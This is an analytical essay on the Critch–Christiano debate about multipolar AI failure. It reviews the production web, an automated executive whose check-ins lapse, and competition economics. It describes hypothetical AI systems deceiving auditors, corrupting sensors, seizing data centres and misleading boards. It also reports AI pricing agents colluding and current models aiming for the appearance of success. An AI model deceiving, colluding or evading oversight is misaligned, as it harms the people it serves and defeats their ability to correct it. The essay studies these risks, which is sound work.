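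Christiano expected an aligned company to automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as it could, all of which is compatible with the second premise. It would differ from other companies in what it did with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them for its owners as other companies work to secure electricity for their factories. If its rivals made this impossible, it would tell its board, so that humans could help avoid a catastrophe.

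An aligned system might fail to do this if it didn't foresee the catastrophe. Christiano allowed that aligned systems could take part in a process without noticing that it was leading to catastrophe, but he said it was hard to judge how likely that was without knowing what the process was.

The third premise rests on Critch's wording. The directors in his story can't tell whose interests the companies are serving, and the machines keep getting what they need while people run out of water and air. Christiano read the sentence about the companies' "true objectives" as an outright statement that they were misaligned. Critch replied that he would have said "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to accept "misaligned". He added that he had meant the ending as a bargaining failure and should have made this clearer.

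So Kosoy and Christiano were right about the stories as Critch had written them. That leaves open whether somebody could rewrite the stories so that each system serves its owners well and everyone still dies. Critch tried to do this in his replies.

### The automated chief executive

Critch imagines a board that has put an automated chief executive in charge of its company. At first they hold regular *alignment check-ins*, in which the executive asks the directors whether its decisions are what they want. But the check-ins slow the company down and it starts to lose to its rivals, so the board tells the executive to skip them more and more often. The executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the directors tell it to go ahead. Other boards are doing the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to do so, partly because of competition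 law.

Critch considers this executive highly aligned because it goes faster on its board's instructions. It keeps the directors happy with each decision, given the competition they face. Over time, companies manage to make deals about simple goals, such as higher output, but not about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Each board accepts its own small losses of alignment while wishing the other boards would not.

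Suppose an automated executive can negotiate a deal in ten minutes, but its board takes two days to approve it. If each deal depends on the one before, a rival that doesn't require board approval can complete 289 deals in the time this company needs for one. Competitive pressure would then force the board to drop the approval step or leave the business.

But the board could let the executive make deals freely and still ask for an honest monthly report, which wouldn't delay any deals. Competition is a much better explanation for why a board would stop approving decisions in advance than for why the executive never mentions that the directors are going to run out of oxygen. In Critch's favour, a report that arrives after thousands of deals may come too late to undo them, and the directors may not understand it.

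Christiano answered that Critch's executive is plainly misaligned. He thought that a system that keeps you happy from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what you really want, is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. If a system will take your property and refuse to return it unless you check on it so often that it can't act quickly, the need for those checks is a sign of misalignment. A system is also misaligned if it behaves well only when you can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to your death. Christiano expected this kind of behaviour if companies put the machine learning of 2021 in charge without any progress on alignment.

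Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a mild form of this in more recent systems. In practice, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed to aim for the appearance of success, although Anthropic's own descriptions suggested that they were very well aligned. AI systems also seemed to make very little effort on tasks that are hard to check, such as conceptual writing. These are one user's impressions of older models, and a low-effort essay is far less serious than human extinction. But the directors in Critch's story also face a task that is extremely hard to check.

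Whether the executive counts as aligned depends on what it knows and what it tells the board:

| What the executive does | Is it intent-aligned? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees that the directors will die and doesn't tell them | No | The system's motives |
| Tries to serve the directors but doesn't foresee their deaths | Yes | The system's competence |
| Foresees their deaths and warns them, but they tell it to continue | Yes | The board's judgement, or the boards' attempts to reach an agreement |

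Critch's executive does warn the board, but only that its decisions will reflect the board's wishes less closely. A sensible board might accept that to stay in business. If the executive also knew that everyone was going to die, this milder warning would be badly misleading, and Christiano would be right to call the executive misaligned. Critch's version therefore requires either an executive that is very good at business but bad at predicting where business is heading, or directors who continue even after being told that they will die.

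People and systems can also share the blame. Critch's post quotes an AI Impacts essay about a man called Bob, whose AI system gives him a great business but shapes the future according to its own strange values. Bob cares more about his business than about what happens to everyone else. The essay argues that this outcome needs both a misaligned system and an owner who is willing to misuse it. Bob likes the deal, so his system isn't failing him by much, unlike the system of a board whose members are about to die.

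### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano used the word "alignment" for a yes-or-no property, while he himself used it for a degree, or for the process of increasing that degree. He argued that researchers will find ways to make systems more aligned but won't make any system perfectly aligned, and that it is dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. Raising 1 to the millionth power gives 1, but raising 0.9999 to the millionth power gives about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

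The calculation is correct, but it isn't obvious that anyone should multiply these numbers. If 0.9999 is the chance that one system avoids causing a disaster, this is the same kind of calculation as Critch's earlier one about a million uses of AI, and it too requires independent failures. Failures often won't be independent, because companies tend to buy the same few models. The answer changes enormously if systems of the same design all fail together:

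| A million systems, each with a 0.9999 chance of being safe | Chance that all are safe |
|---|---|
| All fail independently | About 4 in 10⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 designs with 1,000 copies each, and copies fail together | About 90 per cent |
| One design, and all copies fail together | 99.99 per cent |

The multiplication also assumes that one failure ruins everything. If 0.9999 instead means that each company gives its owners 99.99 per cent of the benefit they could have had, a million such companies together still give their owners 99.99 per cent of it.

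Multiplying makes more sense if each system designs its successor and every generation keeps 99.99 per cent of the alignment of the one before. About 99 per cent would remain after 100 generations, and about 37 per cent after 10,000. Even then, a little correction in each generation would keep the loss small. If each generation added 0.0001 to the gap between the system and perfect alignment, and people then removed a tenth of the whole gap, the gap would grow at first and then level off at 0.0009.

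Critch considered the possibility that a sufficiently aligned system would want to become more aligned. "Aligned" could then mean being in the region around perfect alignment where a system would correct its remaining misalignment. He doubted that this region is very wide, or that anyone could define it without considering how the system's principals bargain with other people.

Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, and thought even a single scale was too simple. But he denied that this helped Critch's argument, because the systems in the stories would be very low on any reasonable scale. They could do something much better for their principals, they know this, and they don't care. He thought the stories are dangerous exactly to the extent that this is true.

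Later in the exchange, Critch made better use of the idea of degrees. He said that the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. The outcome then depends on how much alignment people insist on. A company might test whether a system improves the company's own position and never ask whether a whole economy of such systems would be safe for humans. Christiano couldn't see how the shareholders could do so badly if, as Critch believed, companies had strong incentives to align one system with one user. Critch's point helps explain this, because companies might solve that problem only well enough to sell the product. But Christiano also expected many customers to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that kept the board content and passed the best audits people could understand,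 and he considered this a reason to do more alignment research.

### Systems that care mostly about people

One commenter suggested an example of what Critch might have in mind. Two advanced AI systems each put a weight of 0.9 on human values and 0.1 on controlling resources. Both have been trained to play Nash equilibria with other powerful systems. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless competition for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable, the two systems will together cause that disaster even though each is almost aligned.

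The commenter didn't describe a game with such an equilibrium, but it is easy to invent one. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose there are *N* systems, and human welfare starts at 1. Each system can hold back or grab resources. A system that grabs gains 1 unit of resources and reduces human welfare by 1/*N*. Each system's score is 0.9 times human welfare plus 0.1 times its own resources.

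If every system holds back, each scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A system that grabs gains 0.1 × 1 from the resources and loses 0.9 × 1/*N* from the harm to humans, so its score changes by 0.1 − 0.9/*N*, whatever the others do:

| Number of systems | Change in a system's score if it grabs |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.35 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.01 |
| 100 | +0.091 |

A system therefore gains by grabbing once there are more than nine systems. If they all grab, human welfare falls to 0, and each system scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If they all hold back, each scores 0.9. With only two systems, as in the commenter's example, neither would grab, because the damage to human welfare would lower its score by more than grabbing would raise it.

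In general, if a system gives human welfare a weight of *w* and its own resources 1 − *w*, grabbing benefits it, by its own weights, when *N* is greater than *w*/(1 − *w*). A weight of 0.99 prevents grabbing among up to 99 systems, and a weight of 0.9999 prevents it among up to 9,999. With a million systems, even 0.9999 would not be enough. A very small flaw can therefore matter a lot when many systems share it, even if none of them makes a mistake. This supports Critch's warning about numbers close to 1 better than his own multiplication does.

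Several changes would remove the result:

- If the systems gave no weight to their own resources, they would have no reason to grab.
- If they could make an enforceable agreement, they would all agree to hold back, since each prefers 0.9 to 0.1.
- If a government confiscated whatever a system grabbed, the system would be left with only the loss.
- If each grab reduced human welfare by more than 1/9, no system would find it worthwhile, however many systems there were.
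- If the systems were copies that expected to make the same choice, each would compare 0.9 with 0.1 and hold back.

The commenter doubted the example too. Many alignment researchers imagine a system that plans by predicting what people would approve of after careful thought. Such a system would play a Nash equilibrium only if people would approve of it, and nobody would approve of this one. The commenter also expected systems that are bad at bargaining to be bad at acquiring resources, so they might cripple each other before they could ruin the Earth.

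Perfect alignment with separate owners doesn't remove the incentive to grab. Christiano could say that the 0.1 is the misalignment and that the disaster disappears without it, but suppose the 0.1 measures how much a company's owners care about having extra resources, and the 0.9 measures how much they care about living on a healthy planet. A system that served its owners perfectly would then have the same scores as before, and it would still score higher by grabbing once there were more than nine companies. However, perfect alignment does give every system a reason to tell its owners about the problem and help them negotiate, and it gives the owners a reason to listen.

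### Christiano's story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano describes a disaster in which he thinks every machine is misaligned. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what people want, and *inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective. Christiano put "outer" in the title because his machines keep pursuing what their training rewarded, which he considers one of the least realistic parts of the story. He also assumes that alignment is somewhat harder, and that society handles AI more competently, than he expects.

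Machine learning takes over factories, shipping, construction and much of finance. At first people more or less understand what is happening. Then the factory designs, investments and military plans become too complicated for them, so they judge the systems by results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in war games.

Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, as long as the enemy corrupts the messages coming out of it so that everything looks fine. People fix these problems by penalising systems for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing hundreds of extra cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that people would eventually discover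 and dislike.

This works well for a while. When drones start to threaten cities, new rules make attacks traceable and require whoever is responsible to pay for the damage. People get beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier by every measure they have. Many are frightened, but any country that stops while its rivals continue will become militarily irrelevant.

Eventually machines build and maintain all the systems that are supposed to detect trouble. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell which stories are true. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of components whose purpose they can't work out. Finally, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. They replace the incoming data with data that always looks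 good, which perfectly satisfies their training objective.

Critch asked Christiano to say exactly which machines were misaligned and why. He suspected that people who expected alignment to be enough were making hidden assumptions about what the designers of AI systems want. Christiano answered that all of them were, because they do things that they can easily tell their operators don't want. He gave these examples:

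| Machines | What they do | Why Christiano calls them misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| The financial adviser and the factory | Invest in a fraud and fake earnings | They can predict that their customers will be unhappy when they find out |
| The watchdogs | Frighten or reassure people on request | Aligned watchdogs would honestly explain the risks and suggest policies to reduce them |
| The machines that build and defend the sensors | Leave weaknesses for attackers who will keep up appearances | People want to be safe, not just to receive reports that they are safe |
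| The machines that seize cameras and data centres | Feed them good news | People only wanted good news as a sign that things were going well |

Most of these failures involve many systems, but Christiano thinks it still makes sense to look at the motives of each. To hide a Ponzi scheme, for instance, some system has to write a financial statement that draws the auditor's attention away from the problem. That system considers several statements and picks one that will deceive the auditor. If developers had given it different motives, it would have picked another.

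Christiano claimed that the story had no machine that was trying to help people but failing because of how it interacted with the others. He also allowed for remedies other than better motives. People might have foreseen the danger and made deals to avoid it, put wiser people in charge of more institutions, or created a competent world government.

### How the two stories differ

Critch's companies aim at business results, whereas Christiano's machines aim at whatever people will later judge to be good. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, treat this as a difference in how misaligned the systems are. They compare a training objective to a window through which a system sees the world. The window is fairly wide for Christiano's machines, since it takes in customer complaints, audits and camera footage, and much narrower for Critch's companies, where it shows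 little except output.

A machine whose goals include avoiding complaints won't harm people in ways they would notice until it can control what they notice. A machine whose only goal is output has no such reason to wait. Clarke and Martin therefore expect the production web to cause more obvious accidents along the way and to pass the point of no return sooner. To explain why people would carry on despite the accidents, Critch has to assume stronger competition than Christiano does.

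Clarke and Martin take the goal of maximising production more literally than Critch may have intended, since he offered it as a loose description. But he can't easily avoid their point by making the companies more considerate. The more the companies care about what people think of them, the closer his story gets to Christiano's, in which the machines deceive their owners. If the companies care about people themselves, he needs another explanation for why everyone dies.

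Another commenter thought that each story depends on both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and that fixing either would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed. If they are right, neither failure is the single real cause, though people can still ask which would be easier to fix.

### Are check-ins cheap, and could people keep watch for ever?

One reader of the exchange suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed mainly about how hard it is to hold a check-in. If a small team can put a system back on course in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and Critch's description seems fair. But if correcting it takes a large share of the human effort that went into training it, Christiano's description seems better. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as systems became more capable, and that Critch expected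 them to stay fairly easy but thought companies would give them up anyway because even a short delay would cost too much.

The guess fits both stories. Critch's directors abandon the check-ins because they are slow, while the people in Christiano's story keep checking but no longer understand what they find. A rule that made every company pause for two days would help a lot if Critch is right, but it would help little if Christiano is right, because people still wouldn't understand the machinery after two more days of looking at it.

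Still, the disagreement must be about more than the burden of check-ins. Christiano objected that the executive would let its board die unless the board stopped it. Less burdensome check-ins would make such a system safer to use but wouldn't improve its motives.

The same reader described a possible future in which constant vigilance keeps people safe. The AI systems in it honestly pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval, which isn't quite what people want. People don't fix these goals, but they keep the systems in check through close monitoring, good institutions and limits on competition. The reader thought Critch's emphasis on processes rather than agents made the most sense if this could work. Christiano seemed to think it would nearly always be easier to fix the systems' goals.

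Critch's post endorses a suggestion by Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, that AI safety should learn from organisations that stay safe through vigilance, such as air traffic control. But controllers understand what aeroplanes do, and they don't have to worry that an aeroplane will find ways to falsify the radar data. An AI system whose training rewards good reports might search for ways to falsify them, so adding more monitoring could just give it more data to falsify.

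In Christiano's story, vigilance works for years and then fails completely. His watchdogs could become useless even while people were still fairly good at investigating. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the watchdogs raise 100,000 alarms, of which 100 are real, and investigators judge each alarm correctly 90 per cent of the time. They would confirm 90 of the real alarms, but also 9,990 of the 99,900 false ones. Fewer than one in a hundred confirmed alarms would be real, so it would be very hard to persuade a government to shut down an industry because of one.

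Even given this story, constant vigilance might work as a temporary measure, if it keeps people safe until they learn how to build systems that need less watching. Christiano says the story centres on a world that goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He would find it much less frightening if the change were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He also expects that powerful AI assistants would be doing a huge amount of alignment research during those years, which he left out of the story.

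## Does competition squeeze out human interests?

Watching over AI systems takes time and money, and so does feeding people who no longer do useful work. Critch thinks competition puts anyone who does either at a disadvantage. He argued that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat organisations that also want something else, such as for people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal. But he thought organisations that only accumulate resources would win "very, very slowly", and that looking after people would cost too little to matter.

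Christiano could be right even if human workers can't keep up with machines, since people can live well without working, as retired shareholders do. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that human values might stay competitive even if human labour doesn't. That depends on whether, and how fast, a company or country that spends some of its resources on people falls behind one that doesn't.

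### How fast savers overtake spenders

Christiano gave an example in which people save 99 per cent of their income on average and you save 95 per cent. He estimated that your share of the world will have fallen by about half once the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He didn't show his working, and the derivation and further cases below are not his.

Suppose everyone earns the same rate of return, *r*, and reinvests a fixed fraction of their income. If you save a fraction *s*, your wealth grows at a rate of *rs*, so after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*rst*). If the average savings rate is *S*, the whole economy has multiplied by *G* = e^(*rSt*). Your wealth has therefore multiplied by *G*^(*s*/*S*), and dividing by *G* gives the change in your share:

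share at the end = share at the start × *G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

In Christiano's example, the exponent is 0.95/0.99 − 1, or about −0.04, and 10,000 to that power is about 0.69. You would keep 69 per cent of your share, so his estimate of "about half" was too low and made his argument look weaker than it is. If you began with a tenth of the world's wealth, you would end with 6.9 per cent of the wealth of a world 10,000 times richer, or about 690 times the world's total wealth at the start.

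The formula no longer includes the number of years. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes a little over 300 years to grow 10,000-fold, but one that doubles every year takes just over 13. The accumulators win slowly relative to economic growth, but that may not take many years.

If your return is a fraction *q* of everyone else's, the exponent becomes *qs*/*S* − 1. The table shows how much of your share you would keep after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A return "10 per cent lower" means, for example, 9 per cent a year when others earn 10.

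| What you do differently | How much of your share you keep |
|---|---|
| Save 95 per cent when others save 99 | 69 per cent |
| Save 50 per cent when others save 99 | 1 per cent |
| Save as much as others, but earn a return 1 per cent lower | 91 per cent |
| Save as much as others, but earn a return 10 per cent lower | 40 per cent |
| Save as much as others, but earn a return 50 per cent lower | 1 per cent |

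Christiano's conclusion therefore depends a lot on his numbers. People who spent half their income would be almost squeezed out, and so would people who saved everything but earned half the usual return.

But people who want to stay alive and comfortable can spend a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed fraction of a growing income. Suppose one group spends half its initial income every year and reinvests the rest, while a rival that starts with the same wealth reinvests everything. When the rival's wealth has doubled, the group has 75 per cent as much as the rival. When the rival's wealth has grown tenfold, the group has 55 per cent as much, and its wealth never falls below 50 per cent of the rival's. Christiano thought that keeping people safe at today's quality of life would take quite a low level of consumption. If so, the loss relative to the rival eventually levels off.

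Critch accepted that the cost of supporting humans would be tiny in the long run. But he thought that ignoring human values might give a real advantage early in a take-off with several competing powers. The example gives him some support, because nearly all the damage happens while the economy is still small. If the group spent 95 per cent of its initial income on people, it would end up with about 5 per cent as much as its rival. A country might not be safe with a twentieth of its rival's wealth, and Christiano himself thought that such competition would do harm mainly through war or insecure property rights.

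Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually take far more from heavy savers than these differences would give them. In his example, a 4 per cent tax on the heavier savers' income alone would be enough to stop your share from falling. Critch's companies might move to countries with lower taxes, but Christiano thought those countries' share would grow even more slowly, and that seizures of property in wars would matter much more.

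A lower return handicaps a company more than higher spending does, because the handicap grows with the company. For example, a company that consults people before every deal has to consult them a thousand times as often when it makes a thousand times as many deals. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether caring for humans lowers returns or only raises consumption. Running a hospital for people who don't work is consumption. Refusing to use the cheapest chemical process because it poisons the air lowers returns, and so does waiting for a board of directors to approve each decision. If aligned systems work less well, this alignment tax also lowers returns.

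Christiano thought that achieving human values would take extremely little effort unless aligning one system with one person turned out to be hard. Critch expected that it would also take a lot of effort to get rivals to agree not to sacrifice those values.

### Copying the competition

Christiano expected returns to be about equal for a general reason he called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. If an unaligned AI system finds a good way to get rich, an aligned one can do the same. A system with the goal of helping people and one with the goal of making paperclips would then behave alike until they spent what they had earned.

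He didn't think the assumption was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important was that people might not know how to align AI systems at all. Another was that humans are fragile. An AI system that doesn't need humans can threaten to release a plague, and humans may not be able to make an equally frightening threat in return. Carlsmith adds that a system with good values might refuse to lie or steal, or might pause to consider whether its strategy causes suffering while its rival goes ahead.

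The hardest case in Carlsmith's talk is a competitor he calls a "locust", which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. In the debate with Critch, Christiano cited Shulman's argument about two civilisations racing to colonise space, one of which wants to fill it with happy people and the other only to expand. The first can send out nearly identical probes, with some extra instructions about what to do once the race is over. If those instructions slow a probe by one part in a trillion, it will be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Carlsmith worries that locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy could copy. He doesn't know whether the physics of space travel would give locusts this advantage.

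Carlsmith also distinguishes this problem from an arms race, in which both sides would rather stop. He is optimistic that better technology will help people agree to end arms races, but locusts don't want an agreement. Critch's bargaining failures are like arms races, but his automated companies behave rather like locusts. The companies' owners would gladly sign a treaty to slow down, but if the machines value growth for its own sake, they might not want to honor it. Christiano could then say again that the machines are misaligned with their owners.

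Competition seems to have made people's lives worse in at least one large historical case, the spread of farming, which Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. They couldn't copy the farmers' strategy and keep their own way of life, because that was what put them at a disadvantage.

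Assadi calls a future of this kind *evolutionary*, meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks that a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. The advantage for defenders matters for Christiano's argument, because a group that can defend itself with few resources can survive even if its share keeps shrinking. Assadi also notes that modern countries do many things that seem to hold them back economically. For instance, many restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that such practices survive partly because technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate them, and that they might not survive if technology ever stopped changing.

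Competition might also favour some things that people value. Beren Millidge discussed this possibility in a December 2025 talk, which he published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). According to a commenter on the LessWrong version, parts of the talk suggest that friendship, play, curiosity and even democracy might work best among competing AI systems. The commenter doubted this, partly because an AI system that acquires more computer chips can run copies of itself on them and so needs friends less. Even if Millidge is right, AI systems could be good friends to one another and still leave humans without food.

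### Cultures A, B and A′

Christiano asked Critch where the early advantage would come from. Critch replied with a story about two rival cultures, A and B, that both have very powerful AI and want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture called A′ starts to care more about efficient business than about people. The change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to agree on rules against it. A′ gradually comes to dominate public debate in A and makes A more productive, perhaps by setting up fully automated companies. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power over A′. B responds by letting a similar subculture, B′, develop. Eventually, people who don't much care whether humanity survives hold most of the power, and then they lose control too.

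Christiano and Kosoy's objection to the production web does not apply to this story, because the AI systems serve the members of A′ faithfully and it is the people who have bad values.

But Christiano asked why A′ would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money to have more influence later. Critch answered that when members of B invest, the easiest way to gain influence will often be to fund A′ or copy how it works, which increases the number of A′-like organisations. These organisations share an interest in power, which helps them work together, and they have a reason to persuade B that they are harmless until it is too late.

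Christiano accepted that A′ would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but he didn't see what made it worth copying. The answer matters because B could copy a practice without copying the goals behind it. Suppose A′ does well because its factories schedule deliveries better. A company in B can buy the same scheduling software and spend the profits on schools. The company has to become like A′ only if the advantage comes from not caring about schools, or if it can't get the software without the goals. The second possibility is fairly plausible in Critch's stories, where companies run on software that nobody understands. B might copy a successful management system and find out much later what it was optimizing for. But that would be a failure to align the system with B, so the objection that the story was meant to avoid would apply again.

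### Do shared values help companies cooperate?

To explain why A′ might win, Critch used an idea from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that companies eventually stop growing because large groups of people are hard to coordinate. Employees pursue their own careers, hide information and need managers to check on them. If all the workers were AI systems that shared the chief executive's goals, most of these problems would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI system to outcompete countries that didn't.

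One of the savings comes from merging monopolies. Suppose a company that is the only maker of batteries sells them to the only maker of electric cars. A battery costs 20 to make, each car needs one, and the carmaker has no other costs. At a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* cars. Each company sets the price that is best for itself, with the battery maker choosing first:

| | Separate companies | One merged company |
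|---|---|---|
| **Price of a battery** | 60 | 20 (internal) |
| **Price of a car** | 80 | 60 |
| **Cars sold** | 20 | 40 |
| **Total profit** | 1,200 | 1,600 |

The separate companies each add a mark-up, which drives away customers they both want. The merged company gets its batteries at cost, so it sells twice as many cars and makes a third more profit.

Christiano didn't see how this would help the production web, which consists of separate companies competing for profit and influence. The battery maker gets 800 of the 1,200 in total profit. If it cut its price to 20 to benefit production as a whole, total profit would rise to 1,600, but the carmaker would take all of it. Competitors would soon drive out a company that gave up its profit this way.

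Critch replied, correctly, that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. For example, the carmaker might pay 20 for each battery plus a fixed fee of 1,000, which would leave the battery maker with 1,000 instead of 800 and the carmaker with 600 instead of 400. But they would have to negotiate the fee, as any two companies would, and companies whose owners care about people could make the same deal, so the example doesn't give A′ any special advantage.

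Christiano then asked about the widget industries of the United States and China. Critch seemed to be claiming that the two industries would be better at cooperating to make more widgets than the two countries would be at cooperating to protect their people. But an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would favour the companies that didn't give them away. The United States would also want its companies to sell their discoveries for as much as possible. Christiano asked for a concrete form of cooperation that would be good for the widget industries, bad for the countries and profitable enough to survive.

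Critch answered in general terms. He thought the parts of a company best at making deals with outsiders would be fast and simple, and would care less about human survival than the company as a whole does. These parts would take over, even though each step toward that would look good for the company on its own. Christiano still couldn't see why competition would select for this, and Critch said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post.

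Dai's argument supports Critch's conclusion less well than Critch suggested. Dai argues that a company gains when its AI workers share a goal, whatever that goal is. The workers could all be intent-aligned with one person who is kind, and the company would gain just as much from their unity. Critch also needs the claim that a simple goal such as power is easier to agree on than everything humans care about, which is plausible but not part of Dai's argument.

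An earlier post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, may support Critch's argument more. AI systems might cooperate by merging into one system that pursues a mixture of their goals. A system that lets people switch it off or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging were very profitable, keeping AI systems under human control would itself lower returns.

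### AI sellers that keep prices high

Experiments on pricing come closest to the example Christiano wanted. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four AI sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. The sellers used the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee told each one to maximise its company's long-run profit, showed it the prices from the last 20 rounds, and gave it no way to send messages. Each product cost 1.00 to supply. The price would have been 1.33 if every seller had chosen its best price given the others' prices, and 2.05 under a monopoly.

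Cooperating was risky. When three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can cut its price to 1.50 and raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. Even so, four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would have made, and four Gemini sellers 72 per cent. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent. The GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and they lost customers.

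Each of the successful sellers was doing what its company had asked, and together they made customers pay more. This is real cooperation between rivals, but it doesn't require a shared goal. Each seller probably expects the others to retaliate if it cuts prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents charged more after researchers inserted worries about price wars into their reasoning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patience matters too. Identical agents that cared about future profit raised prices, by 57 per cent with GPT-5-mini and 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, while short-sighted agents lowered them.

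Similarity didn't reliably help sellers collude either. Mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones on average, although a market with one seller from each provider was less collusive. Lee also cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers running the same model colluded no more than mixed pairs did. These results are weak evidence against the idea that similar AI systems work together better, because systems running the same model don't necessarily share a goal, and each seller in Lee's market worked for a different company.

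Lee's most useful result for the debate is that the Gemini sellers, which did most to keep prices high, made less in mixed markets than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers. Those sellers charged a few cents less and took the Gemini sellers' customers. If companies had grown or shrunk according to their profits, the Gemini sellers would have shrunk relative to the sellers that benefited from their high prices. Christiano makes much the same point about companies that give away their discoveries.

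Successful collusion also reduces production and makes owners richer, the opposite of what Critch's companies do. At the monopoly price, each seller in Lee's market sells about 22 per cent less than at the competitive price. For evidence outside the laboratory, Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, whose profit margins rose after both companies in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Customers there lost money, a much smaller harm than losing their air and water.

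### Companies that stop checking

In Critch's scenario, the automated chief executive lost its supervisors because they slowed the company down. There is very little evidence that real companies cut human review for this reason, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it directly. The pricing experiments can't settle the question, because the researchers put the agents in full charge of prices from the start, so no manager had to choose between approving prices and keeping up with a rival. A company might also review less because its AI system has stopped making mistakes. To find out whether competition is responsible, researchers would have to compare similar companies with equally reliable AI systems and see whether they cut review sooner when their rivals did.

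The savings formula gives a rough idea of how much spending on human review could shrink a company's share. Suppose a company makes a profit of 10 per cent on its sales, and a rival is identical except that it spends an extra 1 per cent of sales on human review. The rival's profit is a tenth lower. If its return on investment is also a tenth lower, it will keep only about 40 per cent of its original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

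But reviewers also catch mistakes. If the mistakes would have cost the company more than 1 per cent of sales, review pays for itself, and competition will favour the company that keeps it. The company saves nothing, however, when a reviewer notices that a factory is about to poison somebody else's water, unless the law makes the company pay for the damage. Without such a law, competition would tend to preserve the checks that protect companies from their own AI systems and remove the ones that protect everybody else.

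## Would people with aligned AI advisers stop it in time?

In comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Carl Shulman argued that if AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to the people they worked for, governments would find out that a production web was going to kill everyone, and would stop it. Governments can already make companies pay for poisoning other people's water, or forbid them to do it, and he thought they would do much more than that to stay alive.

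### Shulman's argument

Shulman's reasoning has four premises:

1. A few states hold most of the world's economic and military power, and even more of its AI industry.
2. These states already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction.
3. AI systems aligned with these states' leaders would warn them that unregulated AI, or a war over it, was likely to kill them and everyone else.
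4. The states that could force a slowdown are few enough to bargain with each other, and powerful enough to pay a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller rivals.

To show how concentrated power is, Shulman put the output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Together, the two blocs make up about 42 per cent of that total. But his world figure seems to be adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, while the other figures aren't. At market exchange rates the world economy was then about $85 trillion, so the blocs' share was closer to two thirds. He added that AI and computing are even more concentrated, with only a couple of leading chip firms.

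Governments have a mixed record of acting on warnings, and they have been slow to deal with climate change. Shulman expected them to treat extinction by AI more like nuclear war. Leaders who let AI kill everyone would die too, whereas delaying action on climate change mostly harms other people, many of them not yet born. Another commenter, who also compared AI to nuclear weapons, argued that if states had treated those weapons as ordinary ones, they would have used them in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and might have destroyed each other in the 1950s. Instead there were many near misses, which the commenter took as a sign of strong pressure away from the worst outcome. This is fair evidence that leaders want to survive, but it is subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to consider it if one of those near misses had led to extinction.

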